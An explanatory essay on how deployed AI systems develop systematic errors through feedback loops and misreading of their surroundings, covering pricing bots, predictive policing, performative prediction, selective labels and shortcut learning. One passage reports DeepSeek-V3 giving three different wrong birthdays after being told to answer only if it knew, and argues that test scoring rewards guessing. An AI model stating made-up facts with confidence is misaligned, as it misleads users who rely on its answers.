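# Feedback loops and misinterpretation as sources of algorithmic error in deployed AI systems

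## Systematic error without bad training data

A systematic error goes in the same direction whenever the same conditions recur. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms heavy, averaging ten readings does not correct it. Random error falls on both sides of the right answer, so averaging many cases largely removes it. JCGM, the committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of a measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" over repeated measurements. It adds that the causes may be known or unknown, so a system can err regularly without its operators knowing why.

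Most AI systems now in use learn from examples. Developers collect training data, such as past loans with a record of who repaid or a very large body of text, fit a model to it, and deploy the model on new cases. When such a system repeatedly errs in one direction, the cause is often training data that was mislabelled or left out part of the population. But a system can also develop systematic errors in use even if its training data was correctly labelled and represented the intended setting at the time of training. Its own decisions may change the data it later receives, which is called a feedback loop. It may also draw a wrong conclusion about its surroundings from accurate signals, or its users may misinterpret its output.

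The definition of clean data covers only "the intended setting" and conditions "at the time of training". Many errors arise when a system is used in a different setting or when conditions change after training.

### Bias as deviation from a standard

Researchers usually discuss these errors under the heading of "algorithmic bias". *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" in an older, neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard. An estimate that departs from the true population value has a statistical bias, and a judgment that departs from a moral norm has a moral one. The statement "this system is biased" is therefore incomplete until someone names the standard. Danks and London give the example of two American professions, aerospace engineering (7.8% women) and speech and language pathology (97% women). Both deviate from the population as a whole,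 but whether either deviates from a moral standard depends on what the distribution ought to be, which cannot be determined from the percentages.

The same output can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose that an applicant's race, or an address that correlates with race, helps to predict default in a bank's records. A credit score that uses the variable is statistically unbiased because it tracks the records, but it deviates from a law that forbids lenders to use race. If the bank drops the variable, it satisfies the law but predicts default less accurately. UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a primer from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls this a "forced choice" between two biases.

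Not everyone accepts the neutral usage. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) defines a system as biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, so a systematic error with no unfair outcome does not count. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) still found no agreed definition among experts or governments. It attributed much of the disagreement to motive, since people who want reliable systems tend to use the neutral sense, while people who worry about discrimination include unfairness in the definition. The neutral sense is more useful for explaining why a system errs on clean data, because a pricing program or a missile battery can be persistently wrong without singling out any social group. However, calling a system biased in this sense does not indicate how much harm its errors do.

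### Where bias enters, and what clean data removes

Clean data removes only one of the five sources of algorithmic bias that Danks and London distinguish. UNIDIR's primer applies the same five to weapons.

Training data bias comes from unrepresentative data, so representative data removes it by definition. For example, if developers intend a self-driving car for the whole United States but gather their data only in Pittsburgh, the car will learn Pittsburgh's driving customs. It will then be biased relative to the country, even though it may have no bias relative to Pittsburgh.

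Focus bias concerns which of the available information an algorithm uses. The credit score above is an example. The quality of the records doesn't matter there, because the objection is to using a particular fact, even though it is true. Deliberately ignoring that fact also causes bias, but relative to the statistical standard.

Processing bias arises in the algorithm's own handling of the data. Statisticians often introduce it on purpose. If a hospital's only three patients all survived, its estimated survival rate should probably not be 100%, so an analyst may pull the estimate toward the average for all hospitals. Such estimates are biased, but they vary less from one small sample to the next and may predict better on balance. UNIDIR warns in its primer that a learning algorithm with few examples must rely on assumptions, for instance about how common a given kind of target is. If those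 assumptions are wrong, a weapon will probably show significant bias even if its training data are accurate and its users well trained. UNIDIR bases this argument on how learning works in general and reports no measured case.

Firmer support comes from a mathematical result about language models, the programs behind chatbots. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assume a training text without a single false statement and prove that a model fitted to it will, under stated conditions, still generate falsehoods. They start from an easier task, which is to say whether a given sentence is valid. Half of the test sentences come from the true training text, and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can perform this task: count a sentence as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible erroneous sentences.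 With |V| for the number of valid ones, the result is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv is the rate at which it misclassifies sentences in the "is it valid?" task. The other two terms are often small, because there are usually far more wrong answers than right ones (364 wrong birthdays for each correct one) and ordinary training tends to remove the kind of miscalibration that δ measures. So a model that cannot tell true sentences from false ones will produce false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice its misclassification rate and possibly much higher.

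Birthdays are the standard example because no one can work out a missing birthday from patterns in the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, had already proved a version of this bound. Its argument gives no statistical reason to expect errors about facts that appear several times, or about arithmetic.

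The theorem allows for models that never err. One that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is a bad model of language. The theorem also does not cover the later stage of training, in which developers try to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring encourages guessing at that stage. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it does not know. This scoring pushes models consistently toward answering. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong. The dates varied as random errors would, but the tendency to give a date was systematic.

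Transfer context bias appears when someone uses a system outside its intended setting. A self-driving car trained on American roads would perform badly in Britain, where people drive on the left, even if its data represented American roads accurately. Danks and London concede that the distinction between this and training data bias is subtle, because the same failure would count as a fault in the data if the developers had intended the car for use worldwide. Whether data are faulty therefore depends partly on the system's intended use, which developers do not always document.

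A system that stays in place can also become biased when its setting changes. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call this emergent bias. Friedman and colleagues describe it as arising only in use with real users, typically some time after the design is finished, because of a change in knowledge, the user population or cultural values. They contrast it with preexisting bias, which a system takes over from society, and technical bias, which comes from design decisions. Those two can almost always be found when the system is created. Their example of emergent bias is American educational software that rewards competitive play, which disadvantages students from a more cooperative culture. Inspecting the finished product could not have revealed an emergent bias, because the mismatch between the system and its setting did not yet exist.

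In Friedman and Nissenbaum's account the change comes from outside the system, but the system can also cause it. None of Danks and London's five sources is a feedback loop as such, although they note that an algorithm for allocating healthcare will influence the future population. UNIDIR comes closer with its discussion of loans. If a lending model wrongly rates a group as risky, the bank refuses loans to people in that group and so never collects the repayment data that would have exposed the error.

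### Misreading and misinterpretation

The remaining source on Danks and London's list is interpretation bias, which they describe as a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user, whether a person or another machine, needs. The mismatch can occur even when the algorithm is used in its intended setting and works as designed.

"Misinterpretation" therefore covers at least three failures that are easy to confuse. First, a system may infer the wrong state of the world from accurate sensor signals or data feeds. Second, a person may misread a system's output, like the commander in UNIDIR's example who believes a weapon sorts ships into friendly and hostile when it sorts them into inside and outside a perimeter. Third, another machine may misread the output, as when a monitoring program treats a score for uncertainty about someone's identity as the probability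 that the person is a terrorist. Interpretation bias, as Danks and London define it, covers the second and third failures but not the first, which their scheme would have to place under processing or transfer.

These errors also need different repairs. A system that misreads its surroundings needs a better model or better assumptions. If the output is accurate about what it measures but the recipient misunderstands it, retraining the model on newer data does not help. Danks and London think there are many opportunities for such misunderstanding, since developers can rarely specify exactly what an output means in every context. A human recipient may notice an absurd result and ask about it, but a program will do so only if somebody has written a check for it.

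### Open and closed loops

The vocabulary for feedback comes from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a textbook on the subject, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. A dynamical system is, roughly, any process that turns inputs into outputs over time. The combined system is a closed loop if the connections form a cycle, and an open loop if that cycle is cut. A heater on a timer runs in open loop because the room's temperature has no effect on it. Adding a thermostat closes the loop, since the heater warms the room and the room's warmth then switches off the heater.

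*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies the terms "feedback" and "closed loop" to machine learning. A model uses a person's characteristics to make a prediction, which leads to a decision. The system is in closed loop if that decision affects an earlier part of the process, and the paper names five types of loop according to which part it affects. Retraining alone does not create a loop. If new records join the training data regardless of what the system decided, the system has memory but no feedback. A lender that retrains on repayment records does have a loop, because only people who received loans can repay them. Outcomes that are visible only for the cases a system selected, such as loan repayment, are called selective labels.

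Positive, or reinforcing, feedback amplifies the effect of an input, while negative, or balancing, feedback reduces it. In this usage, the terms do not indicate whether a loop is good or bad, and a thermostat is a useful negative loop. Pagan and colleagues found, however, that some writers on algorithmic fairness call a loop "negative" because its effects are bad. The sign also does not determine whether a system is stable, meaning that it converges to a predictable resting point. Positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, where effects stay proportional to causes. In other systems, a ceiling on the output can limit a positive loop's growth. Negative feedback can still oscillate. Feedback can also reduce an error. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommender system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, then corrected itself as it received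 accurate new observations of the users. A runaway loop, in which each round enlarges the previous round's error, is therefore a special case.

### A book about flies

Very simple rules can produce a runaway loop. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work of developmental biology by Peter Lawrence. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Michael Eisen describes how a member of his Berkeley laboratory went to buy the book and found the cheaper new copy priced at $1,730,045.91. Used copies started at $35.54. Eisen watched the page over the following days and worked out each seller's pricing rule. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

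One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of almost 27% a day, enough to double the price about every three days. The arithmetic fits the record closely. Eisen saw bordeebook's copy reach $3,536,675.57 the day after the discovery. Eight more rounds at the same rate give about $23,698,700, and the peak on April 18 was $23,698,655.93. If bordeebook had begun at around $135, some 51 daily rounds would have taken it there.

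Each rule makes sense alone. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. In his preferred explanation, bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy the book from profnath, so it needed to charge more than profnath did. Testing either program against a rival with a fixed price would have revealed nothing strange, because profnath would have settled just below the rival's price and bordeebook about 27% above it.

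Each program read the other's price correctly every time, and the rules Eisen reconstructed are single multiplications with no training set, so bad data did not cause the error. The error came from treating the rival's price as an independent fact about the market, when after the first few rounds it mostly reflected the program's own earlier price. The feedback loop was positive and linear, and the price kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If the product had been below 1, the same programs would have driven the price toward zero. Eisen notes that neither program had a sanity check on the prices it produced. A simple ceiling would have stopped the rise.

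He concluded that it stopped because somebody finally noticed. On April 19 profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27059 times profnath's.

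## Mathematical models of feedback loops

One multiplication a day describes the booksellers' prices, but most deployed systems have more parts, and a decision can affect any of them. Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by which part the decision changes, and they checked the classification against 24 papers.

A sampling loop changes which people the system is applied to next. Speech recognition products work less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using them, developers collect recordings mostly from native speakers, and the next version may be even more skewed toward native speakers. An individual loop changes the people themselves, as when a news recommender shifts its readers' political opinions. A feature loop changes only what the system records about people. For example, a borrower's credit score rises after a repaid loan, whether or not the borrower has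 become better at managing money. In a model loop, the decision determines which cases enter the training data. An employer, for example, learns how well people do a job only if it hires them. An outcome loop changes the result before anyone measures it. A lender that considers an applicant risky may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

Lending can contain all five types of loop at once, and distinguishing them matters because they cause different errors. Sampling and model loops make the records unrepresentative. Individual loops change the people themselves, though the records may still be accurate. Feature and outcome loops can make a measurement either less or more accurate. In Pagan and colleagues' simulation, the recommender corrected itself through a feature loop.

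### Patrols drawn from an urn

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and those patrols generate new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of coloured balls, an old device in probability theory.

In an urn model of police patrols, one officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer comes across a crime, which happens with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B, the department adds a new ball of the same colour. No ball is added for the other area that day. Every record is true and the officer is equally observant in both areas, so any error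 comes from the feedback loop.

Suppose that the two crime rates are equal. Days without a discovery leave the urn as it was, so only the sequence of additions matters, and each addition is red with a probability equal to the current share of red balls. Start with one ball of each colour. The chance of adding red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the chance of red, black, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The order makes no difference. Any particular sequence of k additions with j reds has probability

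j!(k − j)! / (k + 1)!

and there are k!/(j!(k − j)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(k + 1), whatever j is. After 99 additions, every number of added reds from 0 to 99 is therefore equally likely. In the long run A may receive 5% of the patrols, or 50%, or 95%, and nothing pulls the share back toward the correct half.

If the urn starts with more balls, the long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts, so it depends less on chance and more on the starting mix. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents, which had counts of 609 and 379. If the true rates there were equal, the first region's share would settle close to 62% and stay there.

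When the rates differ, the outcome is no longer a matter of luck. Let x be the share of balls that belong to B. The next ball added belongs to B with probability xλ_B / (xλ_B + (1 − x)λ_A), and subtracting x gives the direction in which the share tends to move:

x(1 − x)(λ_B − λ_A) / (xλ_B + (1 − x)λ_A)

If B has even slightly more crime than A, B's share tends to keep rising from any value between 0 and 1. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. Patrolling in proportion to crime would put the officer in B on 52% of days, but under the urn model the officer ends up there every day.

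That result describes the limit, which the urn can approach extremely slowly. In a large urn, A's count grows roughly as B's count raised to the power λ_A/λ_B, here 10/11. Starting from an even split, B's count would have to grow about 31-billion-fold (9¹¹) before B drew 90% of the patrols. With rates of 10% and 20%, an 81-fold increase is enough. Discarding old records also speeds up the approach, because new discoveries then weigh more against a total that stays small. Ensign and colleagues simulated a version of PredPol, a commercial program, that trained on only the previous 180 days of records.

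Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight and both follow the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives areas with rates of 10% and 20% about 27% and 73% of the patrols, instead of the proportional 33% and 67%. Reports therefore stop the loop from running away, but a limited, permanent error remains. At rates of 10% and 11%, the error is only about one percentage point. The loop therefore distorts patrol allocation most where areas differ, which is also where a forecast would be most useful. Ensign and colleagues doubt that reports follow the true rates. Within the model, they can restore the right proportions by giving less weight to discoveries from heavily patrolled areas.

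### Predictions that change their target

In the urn model, patrols change the crime records but not the crime itself, whereas many predictions also change the outcome they are meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this effect in machine learning and developed a general theory of it in *Performative Prediction*. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, traces related ideas back almost a century to work on economic forecasting.

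Ordinary learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, meaning that each combination of facts and outcomes has a fixed probability. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. For example, a bank that deploys a strict model will face a different population of borrowers than it would with a lenient one.

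There are then two possible goals. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the distribution it produces, so retraining would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if its average error on the distribution it produces is lower than any other model's average error on the distribution that other model produces. The two can differ, as a simplified version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example shows. A coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points. Someone who forecasts 60% will observe heads 62% of the time. Retraining on that result gives a forecast of 62%, which produces heads 62.4% of the time, and the process settles at 62.5%, where forecast and frequency agree.

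The optimal forecast is 66.7%, but the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time, so the forecast is consistently more than three percentage points too high. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable forecast's (0.2333 against 0.2344), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. A developer who selects models purely by their score after deployment may therefore choose one with a systematic error.

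Stability is usually an easier goal in practice than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that anyone can check whether a model is stable by deploying it and retraining once. Confirming that a model is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each evaluated on the distribution it would have caused.

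### When retraining settles

Operators normally respond to shifting data by retraining. Whether this helps depends on how strongly the last forecast affects the next outcome. Hardt's example is the time people spend watching a video. Suppose that a video would hold viewers for 10 minutes on its merits, and that every minute in the platform's forecast adds e minutes, because the platform displays videos with high forecasts more prominently. If the platform retrains on each round's results, then

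next forecast = 10 + e × last forecast

The forecast has a resting point at 10/(1 − e), and each round multiplies its distance from that point by e.

| e | First five forecasts, starting from 0 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8, 19.4 | settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 | grows without limit |
| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9, 15.9 | swings ever wider around 4.5 |

The booksellers' prices obeyed the same equation, with 0 in place of 10 and e at about 1.27. A negative e describes a forecast that defeats itself, such as a navigation program's "fastest route" that fills with traffic once drivers hear of it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, call such loops self-negating and the opposite kind self-fulfilling. (Watch time cannot really be negative or infinite, so in a real system some floor or ceiling would eventually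 interrupt the last two patterns.)

In the well-behaved case, where e = 0.5, the platform forecasts 20 minutes and viewers watch for 20 minutes, so comparing forecasts with results would reveal no error. But the platform itself causes half of that viewing time. Danks and London would insist that whether 20 is an error depends on the standard. It is correct as a forecast, but as a measure of the video's merits it is double what it should be.

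Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, the formula that scores the model's errors. A large γ means the loss curves steeply upward around its lowest point, so a small change in the data cannot move the best model far. A large β means the slope of the loss can change abruptly. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, so if that product is below 1, retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. For squared error in the video example, β and γ are equal, and the condition becomes −1 < e < 1. For each of the conditions, Perdomo and colleagues also construct a case in which it fails and retraining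 never converges.

This left strong feedback largely unexplained, although on many platforms the strong case may be the normal one. Hardt's paper of July 2026 deals with it by adding a penalty on large forecasts, a routine technique that analysts usually adopt for other reasons. With a penalty of size δ, the rule becomes

next forecast = (10 + e × last forecast) / (1 + δ)

which converges whenever e lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. At e = 1.2, a penalty of 0.5 turns the runaway into a forecast that settles at 33.3 minutes. A penalty of 1 makes it settle at 12.5. The number itself therefore means little, since it depends on the penalty. What survives is proportion: a video worth 5 minutes on its merits always ends up with half the forecast of a video worth 10. Hardt concludes that if clicks were 90% the effect of display ranking and 10% the effect of quality, repeated training would still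 end up ranking by quality.

That conclusion holds only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose there is no penalty, and one video is worth 10 minutes with e = 0.2 while another is worth 8 minutes with e = 0.5. Their forecasts settle at 12.5 and 16 minutes. Both forecasts are accurate, but they rank the videos in the wrong order. Hardt's extension to unequal feedback allows for this, because the stable forecasts are no longer proportional to merit. If a platform promotes some kinds of video more heavily than others, retraining may not recover their quality.

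The same arithmetic applies to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If 80% of each round's training text comes from the previous model and the rest is genuine, the gap between the model and genuine text shrinks by a fifth each round; if all of it comes from the previous model, the gap does not change. If developers keep every round's text and add equal amounts of genuine and generated text each time, the gap shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Hardt assumes unlimited data in each round, so the analysis leaves out the sampling errors that can build up when a model learns from a finite amount of its own output.

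### Outcomes that nobody sees

These convergence results all assume that the operator can observe a fair sample of outcomes after deployment. Lenders, employers and courts usually cannot, because they see outcomes only for the people they approve, hire or release, a problem known as selective labels. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as an evaluation problem, since the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

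Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical written applications. A loan officer interviews them and lends to the 50 who make the better impression, of whom 45 repay. Of the other 50, only 25 would have repaid. The bank's records show a repayment rate of 90% for applicants of this type, but the true rate across all 100 is 70%. A model trained on these records will overestimate their repayment rate by 20 percentage points, even though every record is correct. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies this situation with a judge instead of a loan officer.

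When the judge knows things that the data do not record, the analysis in that 2026 paper gives only a range for how well an algorithm would perform. A single figure requires the further assumptions that the recorded facts account for who was selected and that every type of case had some chance of selection.

Selective labels make pessimistic errors more likely to persist than optimistic ones like this one. If the bank lends to all 100, it gets 30 defaults where it expected 10. It loses money on the extra defaults, but the next model will reflect them. Refused applicants leave no repayment records that could correct a pessimistic model, as in UNIDIR's lending example.

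*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can lead to a model arbitrarily far from the stable one that full data would have produced, even if the predictions do not affect anyone's behaviour. A common fix is to fill in the missing outcomes with a second model's estimates. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) takes this approach and distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from those that never occur. For example, an applicant who was not hired has no performance in the job, so a model can only estimate how they would have performed.

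### Good predictions and worse treatment

An outcome loop can hide harm even when every outcome is visible. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove this for medical models in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping most.

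In a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survive for six months when everyone receives radiotherapy. When the fast group is left untreated, its survival falls to 20%, while survival in the slow group stays at 60% because radiotherapy does nothing for those patients. The model's AUC, a standard measure of discrimination, then rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model now distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better because its use has killed some of the patients for whom it predicted death.

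Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if doctors reserve a treatment for patients predicted to do well, and the treatment harms nobody, the AUC after deployment can never be lower than before, however good or bad the model was to begin with. The AUC can also fall because a model helps patients. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them an effective drug, many of the predicted heart attacks no longer happen, so the AUC falls. A hospital that monitors only the AUC may then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

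Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, worsens in the radiotherapy case because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. This shows that outcomes changed, but not whether they improved. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' setting, good calibration both before and after deployment is a sign that the model was useless for the decision, because it means the model either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

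The proofs cover a narrow setting: one yes-or-no fact about each patient, one deployment without retraining, and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. They show that a good score after deployment does not establish safety, but not how often hospitals meet this problem. Retraining could make it worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients with a predicted survival below 10% a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the rule excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may fall further, which would appear to justify the rule. The hospital would also not find out if the technology improved enough to save them.

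### How far the assumptions hold

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires a smooth response, in which similar models lead to similar data. In their counterexample, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. Rules with a cut-off, such as the 10% threshold for life support, can produce such jumps, although a large population with varied circumstances may smooth them out. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) does not require smoothness and gives conditions under which a system's prediction errors either shrink to zero or spread without limit. Shrinking errors are not necessarily a good sign. If buyers rely on a program's estimates of house prices and the program learns from what they pay, its errors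 may vanish because prices have come to follow its estimates.

An operator can retrain without knowing how the world responds to the model, but cannot tell in advance whether retraining will converge. In Hardt's simplest model, three successive forecasts are enough to tell. Forecasts of 0, 10 and 22 give e = (22 − 10)/(10 − 0) = 1.2, so the operator could detect after two rounds that the forecasts are diverging. Real data are noisier. For retraining on finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee tolerates only half as much sensitivity, and the number of fresh cases it requires grows exponentially with the number of facts recorded about each case. Older data may help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class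 of problems. However, Fybish and Susnjak found that practitioners had no straightforward way to judge how strong the effect is in a given application, and they proposed a matrix of strength against impact for this purpose.

The basic theory also assumes that the response never changes. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But people remember earlier predictions, and drivers who have sat in traffic on three "fastest routes" may ignore the fourth. Hardt shows that part of the result survives when the response varies over time. The influence of the starting forecast still fades as long as the feedback stays weak enough in every round, but the forecast may never settle on a fixed value. If a video's merits alternate between 10 and 14 minutes and e is 0.5, the forecast eventually alternates between about 22.7 and 25.3.

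The assumption about delay matters most for stability. If e = −1.5, a fully retrained forecast swings more widely each round. An operator can stabilize it by moving the forecast only 70% of the way toward each round's result, which shrinks its distance from the resting point by a quarter every round. But if each result reflects the forecast from one round earlier, as it might when people take time to react, the same 70% adjustment and the same e produce swings that grow by about 2.5% a round. Loans can take years to default, so a lender that retrains every few months will have deployed several new models before it sees the full effect of the first.

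## Theories of how a well-trained system misreads its surroundings

A system can misread its situation before any feedback loop forms. Its training data record which things occurred together, but many decisions depend on why they did, and even accurate data may not include the reason.

The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the methods tested produced readable if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia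 patients.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, that 25% would die if they stayed at home, and that 11% of all other patients die. The records contain the 5% but not the 25%, which is the figure the admission decision depends on. A program trained on these records to send low-risk patients home would send the asthmatics home first. More records from the same hospitals would only make the 5% estimate more precise. An ordinary test would not expose the mistake either, because the asthmatics in the test records also received intensive care. Treating asthma as a sign of low risk would therefore improve the program's test score.

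The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient one visible weight. The project chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also wrongly learned that asthma was protective, but its developers could see the weight and change it. They could have repaired the networks too, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer interpretable model to 14,199 of the patients, it found the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and they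 suspected that aggressive treatment was again the cause.

The patients were representative of the people the model would judge, but their care was not representative of the care it would lead to.

### Cues that stand in for the thing itself

A model can rely on an incidental feature of its training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by position.

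At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures favours shape. People prefer it because they know what the task is meant to be.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the hospital's scans. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well just by identifying the hospital.

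Unrepresentative data are often to blame, but shortcuts can also cause systematic errors when the data match the setting exactly. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass, both in the training photographs and in use. A program that detects grass will find 95% of the cows and miss every cow on a beach. Its overall score looks respectable, and a larger sample with the same proportions would not change it. Geirhos and colleagues found that opportunities for shortcuts remain even when a dataset grows by several orders of magnitude.

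### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two models trained in the same way on the same data often make different mistakes, so shortcuts in the data cannot be the whole explanation. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-back data. Which one it returns then depends on things unrelated to the task, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting point.

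Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β measures how quickly infected people pass on the disease, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. At the start almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

so early case counts can determine the difference but not the two numbers. Say that infections grow by 0.1 a day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 5 days fits, and so does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20 days. At the peak, the first pair has about 6% of the population infected at once and the second about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same model that they then fitted, so the model's form could not be at fault. Their forecasts of the peak still differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the initial guess for D. Counting early cases more carefully would not settle the matter. Measuring in patients how long they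 stay infectious would.

Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the 50 versions averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A version's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones.

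A more practical test than pixelated photographs used ten versions of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in images of the retina. Again, the versions differed only in their random starting point. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions whose risk estimates had been almost equally reliable on the four familiar camera types behaved quite differently on the new one. A clinic that bought one of the ten could not have predicted from its standard test score how well it would work with the new camera. Each version may make consistent errors, but which errors it makes depends partly on its random starting point.

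### The brake light

Systems that act have a further problem, because their actions change their later inputs. In imitation learning, a model learns a task by copying recordings of an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which two models learn to drive this way. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the car may never begin to brake.

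The recordings do not correct this. If a typical braking manoeuvre lasts 50 frames of video, with the light off in the first frame and on in the other 49, the rule "brake if the light is on" is right in 98% of the braking frames. It is wrong only in the first frame, when the driver reacts to a pedestrian.

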